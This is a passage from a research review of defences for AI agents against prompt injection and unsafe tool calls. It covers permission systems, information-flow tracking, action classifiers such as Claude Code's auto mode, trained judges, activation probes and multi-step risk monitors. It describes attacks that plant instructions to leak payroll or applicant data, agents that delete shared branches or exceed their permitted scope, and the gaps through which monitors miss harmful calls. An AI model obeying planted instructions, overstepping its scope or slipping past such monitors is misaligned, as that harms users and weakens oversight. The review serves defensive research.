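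Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to two existing development kits, LangChain and OpenAI Agents SDK, and to the agent product OpenHands. About 1% of attacks succeeded in each. With OpenHands, Progent ran as a proxy, a separate server between the agent and its tools. A proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it cannot check tools built into the agent. The tests still used AgentDojo tasks, so they show that Progent can be added to real software but don't measure how well it works in daily use.

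### Tracking where data came from

FIDES addresses both weaknesses of the payroll rule by attaching two labels to each piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted.

Software works out the labels of anything derived from several sources. If the finance director, the HR director and a payroll clerk may read file x, and the finance director, the HR director and a team leader may read file y, then only the two directors may read a summary of both. In general, readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y). The summary is untrusted if either source is. Tools pass the labels on when they write data, so a summary saved today would still have the same labels tomorrow.

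Two policies use these labels. The first allows a tool call to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced it. In the payroll case, the first would stop the salaries from reaching an outsider, and the second would stop a planted instruction from directing the email at all.

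Applied simply, the second policy would stop most useful work, because an agent that has read one outside email can then do nothing consequential. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The main model calls the tool that reads the emails.
2. The software stores their text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
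3. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the text, and the software stores the summary in another variable.
4. The main model calls the Slack tool and gives the name of the summary variable as the message.

An instruction in the emails could distort the summary, but it could not make the agent send another message, because the main model never reads the instruction.

FIDES guarantees that data does not pass directly to a recipient the policy excludes. This guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Tallam and Miller give an example of such a leak in a similar system, in which a program takes a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Anyone with the access log can then learn the number by counting the requests. FIDES also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the labels are correct.

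By Costa and colleagues' own count, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded with the policies on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 3 successes, but Costa and colleagues discounted cases where the software had blocked the call, as well as cases where an attack changed only some text or did something the policies allowed. An attacker might well count some of the cases in that second group as successes. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to guess which fields an attacker might reach.

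The next table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack, using GPT-4o.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with having no checks, and in that comparison average task completion falls from 84% to 50%. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids.

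### A plan made before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, goes further by having the model plan before it reads any untrusted data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that calls them. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The data can affect which of the program's branches runs but cannot add new ones.

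For the payroll task, the program might read the file, have the second model summarise it and email the summary. A planted instruction could not add another email. But if the program takes the recipients' addresses from the file, an attacker who edited the file could choose who receives the summary. So CaMeL also tracks where each argument came from and checks it against security policies. Its protection depends on those policies and on a trustworthy user request. Tallam and Miller note that large organisations may struggle to maintain consistent policies for hundreds of tools.

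Reports of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. Tallam and Miller repeat 67% for AgentDojo. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested CaMeL with four models on a benchmark meant to reflect changing, realistic conditions, and CaMeL completed no tasks with any of them. A program written in advance probably works badly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. But a score of zero with all four models could also mean that the test setup did not suit CaMeL.

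CaMeL's policies seem to provide much of its protection, but also to cause much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends notifications and a third coordinates them. Each agent ran CaMeL, without security policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its request to the notification agent.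 That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. They extended AgentDojo to several agents and found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. So the weakness is real, but the benchmark's standard attacks rarely exploited it.

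### Harm through permitted calls

Critics of fixed rules object that nobody can foresee every harmful use of a permitted tool. If the payroll assistant may email the HR director, a rule about recipients will not stop it from sending her false figures. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tested another permission system on AgentDojo, traced 14 cases (78% of those it classified) to attacks that used the same type of action as the user's task. If the user and the attacker both want a payment, a rule about payments in general treats both payments the same way.

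More precise rules help with some of these cases. For example, a rule could allow payments only to accounts the user has named. But Progent had a similar problem on ASB, a second benchmark for prompt injection. It cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could spot these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

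In other cases, more precision does not help because the user has told the agent to act on instructions in the data. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the runs that *The LLMbda Calculus* reports for CaMeL without policy checks, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file asked for, using any available tool. The model had followed the user's request correctly, but this gave the attacker control of the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of data tracking rather than a flaw in one system.

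The designers mostly reply by narrowing their claims. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among valid options, and attacks that change only the agent's text. They present Progent as one defence among several. This is a fair reply, but a score of zero on AgentDojo therefore does not show that an agent is safe. To catch the remaining cases, a person or an action classifier would have to judge what the call is for.

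### Recovering the blocked work

A second objection is that strict rules block too much. One reply is that better models will lose less performance under them. In the travel suite, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at using the hidden variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their system tended to reduce performance less as models became more capable. But even a better model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

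Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for actions that could do more damage. Reading open data would need only a basic check, moving a file to a shared folder might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need full checks and a person's approval. This seems sensible, but they present no test of CaMeL with these tiers.

A safeguard can also help the agent correct a blocked call. Progent returns an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. *LEANGUARD* describes a system that can return feedback to the model or repair the call directly, with a mathematical proof that the repaired call satisfies the policy.

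Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, measured how much corrections help. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Their safeguard intercepts each proposed call before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block or corrective feedback. After feedback, the agent can revise its plan and try again, up to twice. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. Three guardrails run at the same time:

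- Argument validation checks that the call has the required inputs and that they make sense in context.
- The tool coverage check looks for a necessary call that the agent has skipped.
- The relevance and cost check looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

The guardrails raised the overall scores of six models by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, and did worse than the guardrails for every model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails corrected 30 of 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) and caused 2 of 429 successful ones (0.5%) to fail.

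Most of these failures were errors in using tools, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts, so a 20% recovery rate does not mean that the guardrails prevented 20% of harmful actions. Some scenarios included prompt injections, but Naik and colleagues do not report how many of those the guardrails stopped. The scoring may favour the guardrails, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, judged the results and powered all three checks.

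That last detail also means the guardrails were not entirely "rule-based", as the paper describes them. Software can test whether a required field is empty, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether a call was relevant and whether a necessary step was missing. The improvement is therefore better evidence for having a second model review an agent's calls than for fixed rules.

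## Can a second model judge an agent's actions before they run?

A second model can catch harmful calls that no fixed rule describes, because it can compare a proposed call with what the user asked for. However, its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be right. In most tests, the stronger action classifiers missed between 3% and 17% of harmful calls, but the miss rate was 81% in a test of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their false alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to almost 50%.

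### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's machine. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with an action classifier. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for several subscription plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

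Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

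1. Claude Code applies fixed permission rules, which can block a command, refer it to the user or allow it. The agent can also read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without any check by the classifier.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the classifier receives the command, the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's own text or the results of the tools.
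3. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs.
4. If the first stage flags the command, the same material goes through a second stage, in which the classifier reasons before it answers. This stage can clear the command.
5. If the second stage also blocks the command, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

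The classifier should block the deletion in this case, because the request was vague and the command irreversible.

Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary language, and users can add their own. According to Anthropic's documentation, some rules, such as the one against sending data outside, apply whatever the user says, while others allow an action if the user has asked for exactly that action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Because a model has to interpret both the rules and the user's request, the documentation recommends a fixed rule for any action that must never run. But a fixed rule can also miss cases. One that matches commands beginning with `git push` does not match the same operation written as `git -C folder push`.

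### What the classifier does not receive

Anthropic withholds the agent's text from the classifier so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and it withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate scanner checks the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic tried including the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overreaching actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

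The drawback is that the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. For the payroll assistant, a classifier with this view could flag an outside address that might not belong to "the people who need it", a condition that is hard to write as a rule. But it could not detect false figures in an email to the HR director, because it would never receive the payroll file.

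The classifier also checks tasks that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives those instructions as though the user had written them, the same confusion that defeated CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' example.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | After the first stage | After both stages |
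|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also cleared some harmful calls that the first stage had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that was a net improvement.

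The 17% figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but those cases are less realistic.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same subtle cases that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate, and collecting more cases in the same way would not correct this.

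### Harder tests

To develop methods for testing such monitors, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs during a two-week pilot (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Anthropic hardened the classifier in response and reports that its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though those figures include attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, but Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the hardened version.

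*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much less favourable result. In 128 scenarios where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Machine Heart notes that every unsafe one of these edits counted as a miss.

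The 81% therefore measures auto mode as a whole, not just the classifier's judgement. Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can review them through version control, the software that records each change. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but less so if the edited file controls a live system. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, so the results are weak evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical systems, although in its own study the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

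### Training a judge

Auto mode gives instructions to a general-purpose model. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, specifically to check tool calls. The resulting model, TS-Guard, takes as input the user's request, the tool descriptions, the proposed call and the whole run so far, including tool results. It outputs a short analysis and then three judgments: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to a planted attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

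The researchers trained the judging model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that started at 1 and fell by one third for each wrong answer. A model that correctly called an action unsafe but missed the planted attack behind it would receive two thirds. In their experiments, this reward produced fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety verdict alone.

The table shows results on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, none of which came from the training data. The miss rates follow directly from the paper's figures, and the false alarm rates from its accuracy scores and case counts. A verdict of "controversial" counts as an alarm in every row except the second.

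| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 11% | 7% |
| TS-Guard, alarm only for "unsafe" | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without this training | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 4% |

Llama Guard, a filter made for conversation, missed most of the harmful calls. GPT-4o missed none, but it also flagged most harmless calls, apparently because planted text anywhere in the run was enough for it to flag a call. Training mainly taught the Qwen model to stop flagging harmless calls for this reason.

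TS-Guard did worse on steps from AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be harmful. It missed only 3% of the unsafe or controversial steps but flagged 46% of the safe ones (about 95 of 206). Its reported accuracy was still 85% because most of the steps in that set were not safe.

The software's response to an alarm also matters. With GPT-4o as the agent, planted attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 56% of the time without a guard. TS-Guard cut that to about 1%, whether the software ended the run at the first alarm or returned TS-Guard's analysis to the agent. But the agent completed 43% of users' tasks when it received the analysis, 27% when it had no guard, and 21% when alarms ended the run. In another test, 26% of attacks succeeded when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7% when it received the full analysis.

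Each check took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 for GPT-4o. The feedback lengthened the agents' input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Turning written policies into a score

A judge can also work from an organisation's written policies. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as company handbooks and sort them by the type of action they govern. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules, gathers facts from the run and checks which rules the action would break. Two small models are fine-tuned to help gather these facts.

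ShieldAgent gives each rule a weight learned from labelled examples. It uses the weights to calculate probabilities for acting and not acting, and allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε, a threshold the user can set. Suppose the action would break one rule and not acting would satisfy it. If the rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.1, they are about 0.475 and 0.525, a difference of −0.05. With ε set to −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second.

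ShieldAgent's weights keep a badly extracted rule from blocking everything, but they can also allow an action that breaks a rule. It therefore enforces rules less certainly than the fixed-rule systems it resembles.

ShieldAgent correctly classified about 91% of runs from six web environments, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. GPT-4o with the complete policy in its prompt classified about 75% correctly, with a false alarm rate of about 7%. The ShieldAgent paper also reports a recall of 90.1%, which is the share of broken rules that ShieldAgent identified rather than the share of harmful actions it caught.

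Chen and colleagues then had ShieldAgent check a web agent's steps while the agent worked. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of the agent's completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%, so about half still breached a policy. ShieldAgent was also slow, taking 31 to 34 seconds and about ten GPT-4o queries per sample.

### How much should the judge read?

Auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier, while TS-Guard reads them. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) varied whether the classifier saw tool results. They collected 4,897 tool calls from agents doing penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission). The tasks tempted the agents to go beyond what the user had allowed, for instance by changing a record when they had permission only to read it. Five professional testers labelled every call, and by majority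 vote 7.7% were out of scope.

Eight general-purpose models then judged the same calls from prompts, without special training. The table gives the miss rate, then the approximate false alarm rate, for three of them. The false alarm rates are calculated from the paper's figures for precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of violations caught).

| What the judge read with the call | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
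|---|---|---|---|
| General policy only | 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Policy and user's request | 21% / 10% | 6% / 13% | 19% / 9% |
| The same, plus earlier calls | 13% / 7% | 14% / 9% | 57% / 3% |
| The whole run | 14% / 6% | 16% / 8% | 56% / 3% |

Caldwell and colleagues conclude from the first row that a fixed policy cannot enforce the scope of a task. But their policy told the judges to compare each call with the user's instruction, which the judges did not receive in that setting, so the result was almost inevitable. It shows that a judge needs to see the user's instruction, but a precise rule written for the task, such as a list of permitted servers, might still work.

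Adding context beyond the request had mixed effects. Including earlier calls helped GLM-5.2, an open model, but made Sonnet 4.6 miss far more violations. This is worrying for auto mode, whose classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and received much the same material. But the instructions and tasks were different, and each configuration ran only once, so the 57% figure is not an estimate of auto mode's miss rate.

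The full run added little to any of the three, which supports Anthropic's decision to leave tool results out. Caldwell and colleagues did not include attacks aimed at the judge, so their results don't show how much that decision improves safety.

For a limited budget, the paper recommends GLM-5.2, shown the request and earlier calls, at $3.22 per 1,000 calls. Where a single violation would be unacceptable, it recommends Opus 4.8, shown only the request, at $4.20 per 1,000. Opus 4.8 missed the fewest violations in this setup, but it flagged 19% of all calls, and about six in ten of those flags were false. Some of the errors are debatable, since the human testers disagreed on 12% of the calls.

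### Warnings from inside the model

Some monitors read the agent's internal activations instead of its text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. In principle, a probe could flag a harmful call before the agent proposes it.

Published results conflict, and Sinha argues in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) that much of the conflict comes from how researchers test probes. A probe may detect exposure (the agent has read a planted instruction) or commitment (the agent is going to obey it). A test that compares successful attacks with ordinary runs cannot show which one the probe detects.

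Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B on 280 AgentDojo cases. The model obeyed a planted instruction in 141 cases and did not obey one in 99. The other 40 contained no attack. A probe trained to separate the 141 from the rest gave an early warning in all 141. But it had learned to detect exposure to a planted instruction rather than obedience to it, so it also gave a warning in all 99 cases where the model had not obeyed. It gave a warning in 18 of the 40 cases without an attack as well.

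Sinha then trained and tested probes only on the attacked cases. The best probe scored 0.853, where the score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The activations therefore contained the signal, but a simple classifier that used word frequencies in the visible text scored 0.855, so access to the model's internals brought no advantage here. The probe's score also fell to 0.57 on attacks with different wording, while a simpler probe scored 0.76.

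The evaluation implies that researchers should report exposure and commitment separately, train on attacked cases if they want to predict commitment, and compare every probe with a good text classifier. They should also hold out whole tasks and types of attack for testing. By these standards, some impressive results are narrower than they seem. For example, Sinha cites Dong and colleagues, whose probes scored above 0.9 on unseen attacks across eight models, but for detecting exposure rather than commitment.

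Even a good probe may add little once the agent has proposed a call. In Sinha's experiment, a check on the tool's name caught every harmful call, because harmful calls were defined by tool name. The probe's advantage was that it could warn up to two steps earlier. Developers who use a commercial model through its maker's servers usually cannot read the activations a probe needs.

### Does the judge share the agent's blind spots?

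The judge and the agent may have learned from similar data and may make similar mistakes. If the judge tends to fail on the same actions that the agent gets wrong, its average miss rate understates how often the agent's bad actions will get through. Auto mode seems particularly exposed to this problem, since one Claude model judges the actions of another. Hiding the agent's text from the judge prevents persuasion, but it doesn't help if both models misread the user in the same way.

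The misses that Anthropic examined fit this pattern, because both the agent and the classifier treated a vague request as permission. But another company's model or a person might have read the request the same way, so these cases do not show that the models' common origin caused the misses.

Sinha provides more direct evidence by asking Qwen2.5-7B about planted instructions. The model recognised them from the visible text almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00. It scored only 0.62 when predicting whether it would obey them, and 0.44 on attacks with new wording. The word-frequency classifier did much better on the same cases. So a model can recognise an attack and still predict its own response poorly. However, this was a small model, and predicting an action is harder than judging one that the agent has already proposed.

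The results for TS-Guard are more reassuring. Although it is a Qwen-family model, it cut the success rate of planted attacks on the ASB benchmark by about 92% for both a Qwen agent and GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, the reduction was 90% for the Qwen agent and 98% for GPT-4o. Mou and colleagues did not design this as a test of shared blind spots, and the two agents were not equally vulnerable initially. Still, the large difference between TS-Guard and the Qwen model without TS-Guard's training suggests that a judge's errors depend heavily on its training, not just on which model it came from.

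A proper test would compare each judge's misses on runs by its own model with its misses on runs by other models. The ScopeJudge data could be used for a first attempt, because Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were both agents and judges. Caldwell and colleagues mention this overlap only as a possible source of bias and leave the analysis to future work.

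## How can a monitor notice harm that builds up over many steps?

A monitor can notice harm that builds up over many steps if it keeps a running record of the agent's actions or reads the whole trajectory at each check. In published tests, both methods caught more harm than checks that judged one step at a time. However, the monitors' designers wrote many of the test cases, and there is little evidence about false alarms in long runs of real work. A record can also carry over between sessions, or from a chat to an agent task, but these tests mostly cover single runs.

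*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how unsafe actions accumulate as an interaction gets longer. The researchers gave 13 models tools and policies to follow in 35 workplace scenarios, while another model played the user. A hostile user might start with a legitimate request to summarise a sales report, then ask for individual customers' records, claim a manager's approval and ask the agent to send the data outside. The interactions averaged 14.7 turns. The table shows how often five of the models carried out a forbidden action when the researchers allowed one, four or eight turns, or the full interaction.

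| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% |

Some increase is inevitable because every turn is another chance to fail. A constant 5% risk per turn would add up to more than 50% over 15 turns, so GPT-4o's rise to 22% does not show that later turns are more dangerous than early ones. A version in which the simulated user could not see the agent's previous reply gives better evidence that the history matters. GPT-4o's full-length rate was 11% in that version, compared with 22% when the user could adapt to its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 1%, compared with 4%.

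Some models also refused at first and complied later, so an early refusal doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing for the rest of the run. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They timed 16 failures and found none in the first four turns, but this small sample can't be typical, because Mistral Large 3 failed within four turns in 35% of cases.

### A running risk level

Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose example the payroll case follows, built a monitor called SafetyDrift that reduces an agent's history to three facts.

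| Component | Possible values, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Most sensitive data the agent has accessed | None, public, internal, sensitive, credentials |
| Most powerful type of tool it has used | Read only, write files, run code, use the network |
| Whether its actions can be undone | Fully, partly, not at all |

The software tries twelve rules in order to give each of the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The values for data and tools can only go up, so a salary file that the agent read ten steps ago still counts. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning that the agent can never leave it, because harm such as a wrongly sent email can't be undone.

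If salaries count as sensitive data, the payroll run goes through these states:

| Step | Data | Tool | Can be undone | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Read only | Fully | Safe |
| Read the payroll file | Sensitive | Read only | Fully | Mild |
| Write the summary | Sensitive | Write files | Partly | Mild |
| Email it outside | Sensitive | Network | Not at all | Violated |

A monitor that waited for the last row would be too late, so SafetyDrift estimates how likely the agent is to get there. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to calculate how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step. From mild, agents stayed at mild 74% of the time, moved to elevated 13% of the time and went straight to violated 13% of the time. From elevated, they moved to violated 7% of the time. The chance that an agent at mild will reach violated within two steps is therefore

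0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24.

The chance of a violation within five steps is 46%, but it depends heavily on the type of task. For an agent at the mild level, it is 85% in research and communication tasks but less than 5% in system administration or debugging. The monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each type of task, and intervenes when the chance passes a set threshold. In the payroll case, it would probably intervene as soon as the agent opened the file, two steps before the email. The developer can configure it to block the agent, warn it, suggest a safer action or ask a person.

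Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from their model, in which risk never falls and each level has some chance of leading to a higher one. The conclusion has little practical meaning, as they partly acknowledge, because agents finish their tasks and stop. The recorded runs averaged about eight steps.

On 72 test runs, SafetyDrift missed 2 of the 38 violations and flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. The step-by-step judge missed 18 violations and flagged 13 safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions as well made little difference, as it then missed 16 violations and flagged 16 safe runs.

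These results are weaker evidence for the value of tracking an agent's state than they seem. In the runs Dhodapkar and Pishori collected, all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. In a test set with the same mix, this rule would miss about 1 of 38 violations and flag about 4 of 34 safe runs, slightly better than SafetyDrift's score. The record of the agent's actions may help time a warning, but on these figures it does not improve detection.

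SafetyDrift's definition of a violation is also crude. It checks which tool the agent called but not what the email contained, and the researchers labelled the test runs the same way. A payroll summary sent to the HR director would count as a violation, and so would one from which the agent had removed every name. Some of the violations that the step-by-step judge "missed" may therefore have been harmless emails.

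### What session memory adds

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a more detailed record. The agent submits a plan before it acts. Each step lists a tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, its estimated cost, and whether it is irreversible or involves sensitive data. Nine fixed rules check the plan, a separate check searches the arguments for things like passwords and suspicious web addresses, and a small statistical model scores the overall risk. The monitor then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or returns it to the agent for revision.

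By default, NEXUS judges each plan separately. Hossain and colleagues added a session memory with four items:

- the sensitive items exposed so far
- all the permissions accumulated so far
- the number of repeated unsafe attempts
- the total cost

The test of NEXUS's memory covered 120 sessions. In 95 of them, the agent gradually did something unsafe, such as moving data outside over several steps, acquiring more and more permissions, or trying again after an unsafe attempt. The other 25 sessions were legitimate. Without memory, NEXUS caught none of the 95 turns at which it should have intervened. With memory, it caught all 95 and interrupted none of the legitimate sessions.

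Hossain and colleagues wrote these sessions and built the unsafe ones so that no single step would show the whole pattern. A step-by-step check was therefore almost certain to fail. The test confirms that a monitor needs memory to catch such cases, but it can't show how common they are, or how often a memory of these four items would be enough in real work. Because the test had only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. On a separate set of synthetic plans, the version without memory did catch some cases of gradual escalation.

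NEXUS's other results suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem. In a harder test, which its designers wrote without using the vocabulary of its rules, it interrupted 16 of 35 plans it should have allowed. On AgentHarm, it flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and about 68% of the harmless ones (the second figure is calculated from the published scores). Harmful and harmless tasks in that benchmark often use the same tools, so a monitor that receives only the plan's structure can barely distinguish them. Neither test used the session memory, but it stores the same kinds of information, so it would probably have the same difficulty.

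### Forecasting from the whole run

A model that reads the trajectory itself can pick up connections that a short list of facts leaves out. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up graphics software on a shared computer. The software depends on a particular driver version. Later, the agent plans to install a newer driver for an unrelated job, which would break the earlier setup. The installation looks routine unless the monitor has a record of the first task and infers the conflict.

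Their guard model, VANGUARD, makes two passes at each step. It first reads the user's request and the run so far, and writes a short forecast of what is likely to happen. It then reads the same material again together with the forecast, and judges whether the run is safe. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated runs, which GPT-5.5 had labelled. During training, a forecast earned the reward

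(1 − λ) × similarity to what happened next + λ × quality of the verdicts based on it.

The number λ sets the balance between an accurate forecast and a useful one. Weighting the two equally gave the best overall results. With λ at 0.75, average attack success on three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but so did the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks the agent completed, from 68% to 46%.

The next table gives attack success rates on four benchmarks. AgentLAB spreads its attacks over many turns, and LPS-Bench tests whether agents plan long computer tasks safely. TS-Guard is the judge that Mou and colleagues trained.

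| Benchmark | No guard | TS-Guard | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 16.3% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 33.2% | 7.5% |

The advantage is largest on LPS-Bench, where forecasting should matter most. Xiong and colleagues also trained a version without forecasting, and its attack success rate there was 21.1%, compared with 7.5% for the guard with forecasting. Forecasting therefore seems to help, but the version without it still beat TS-Guard, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from the training data. Giving the guard a summary of what really happened next, which is impossible in practice, lowered its rate only from 7.5% to 5.3%.

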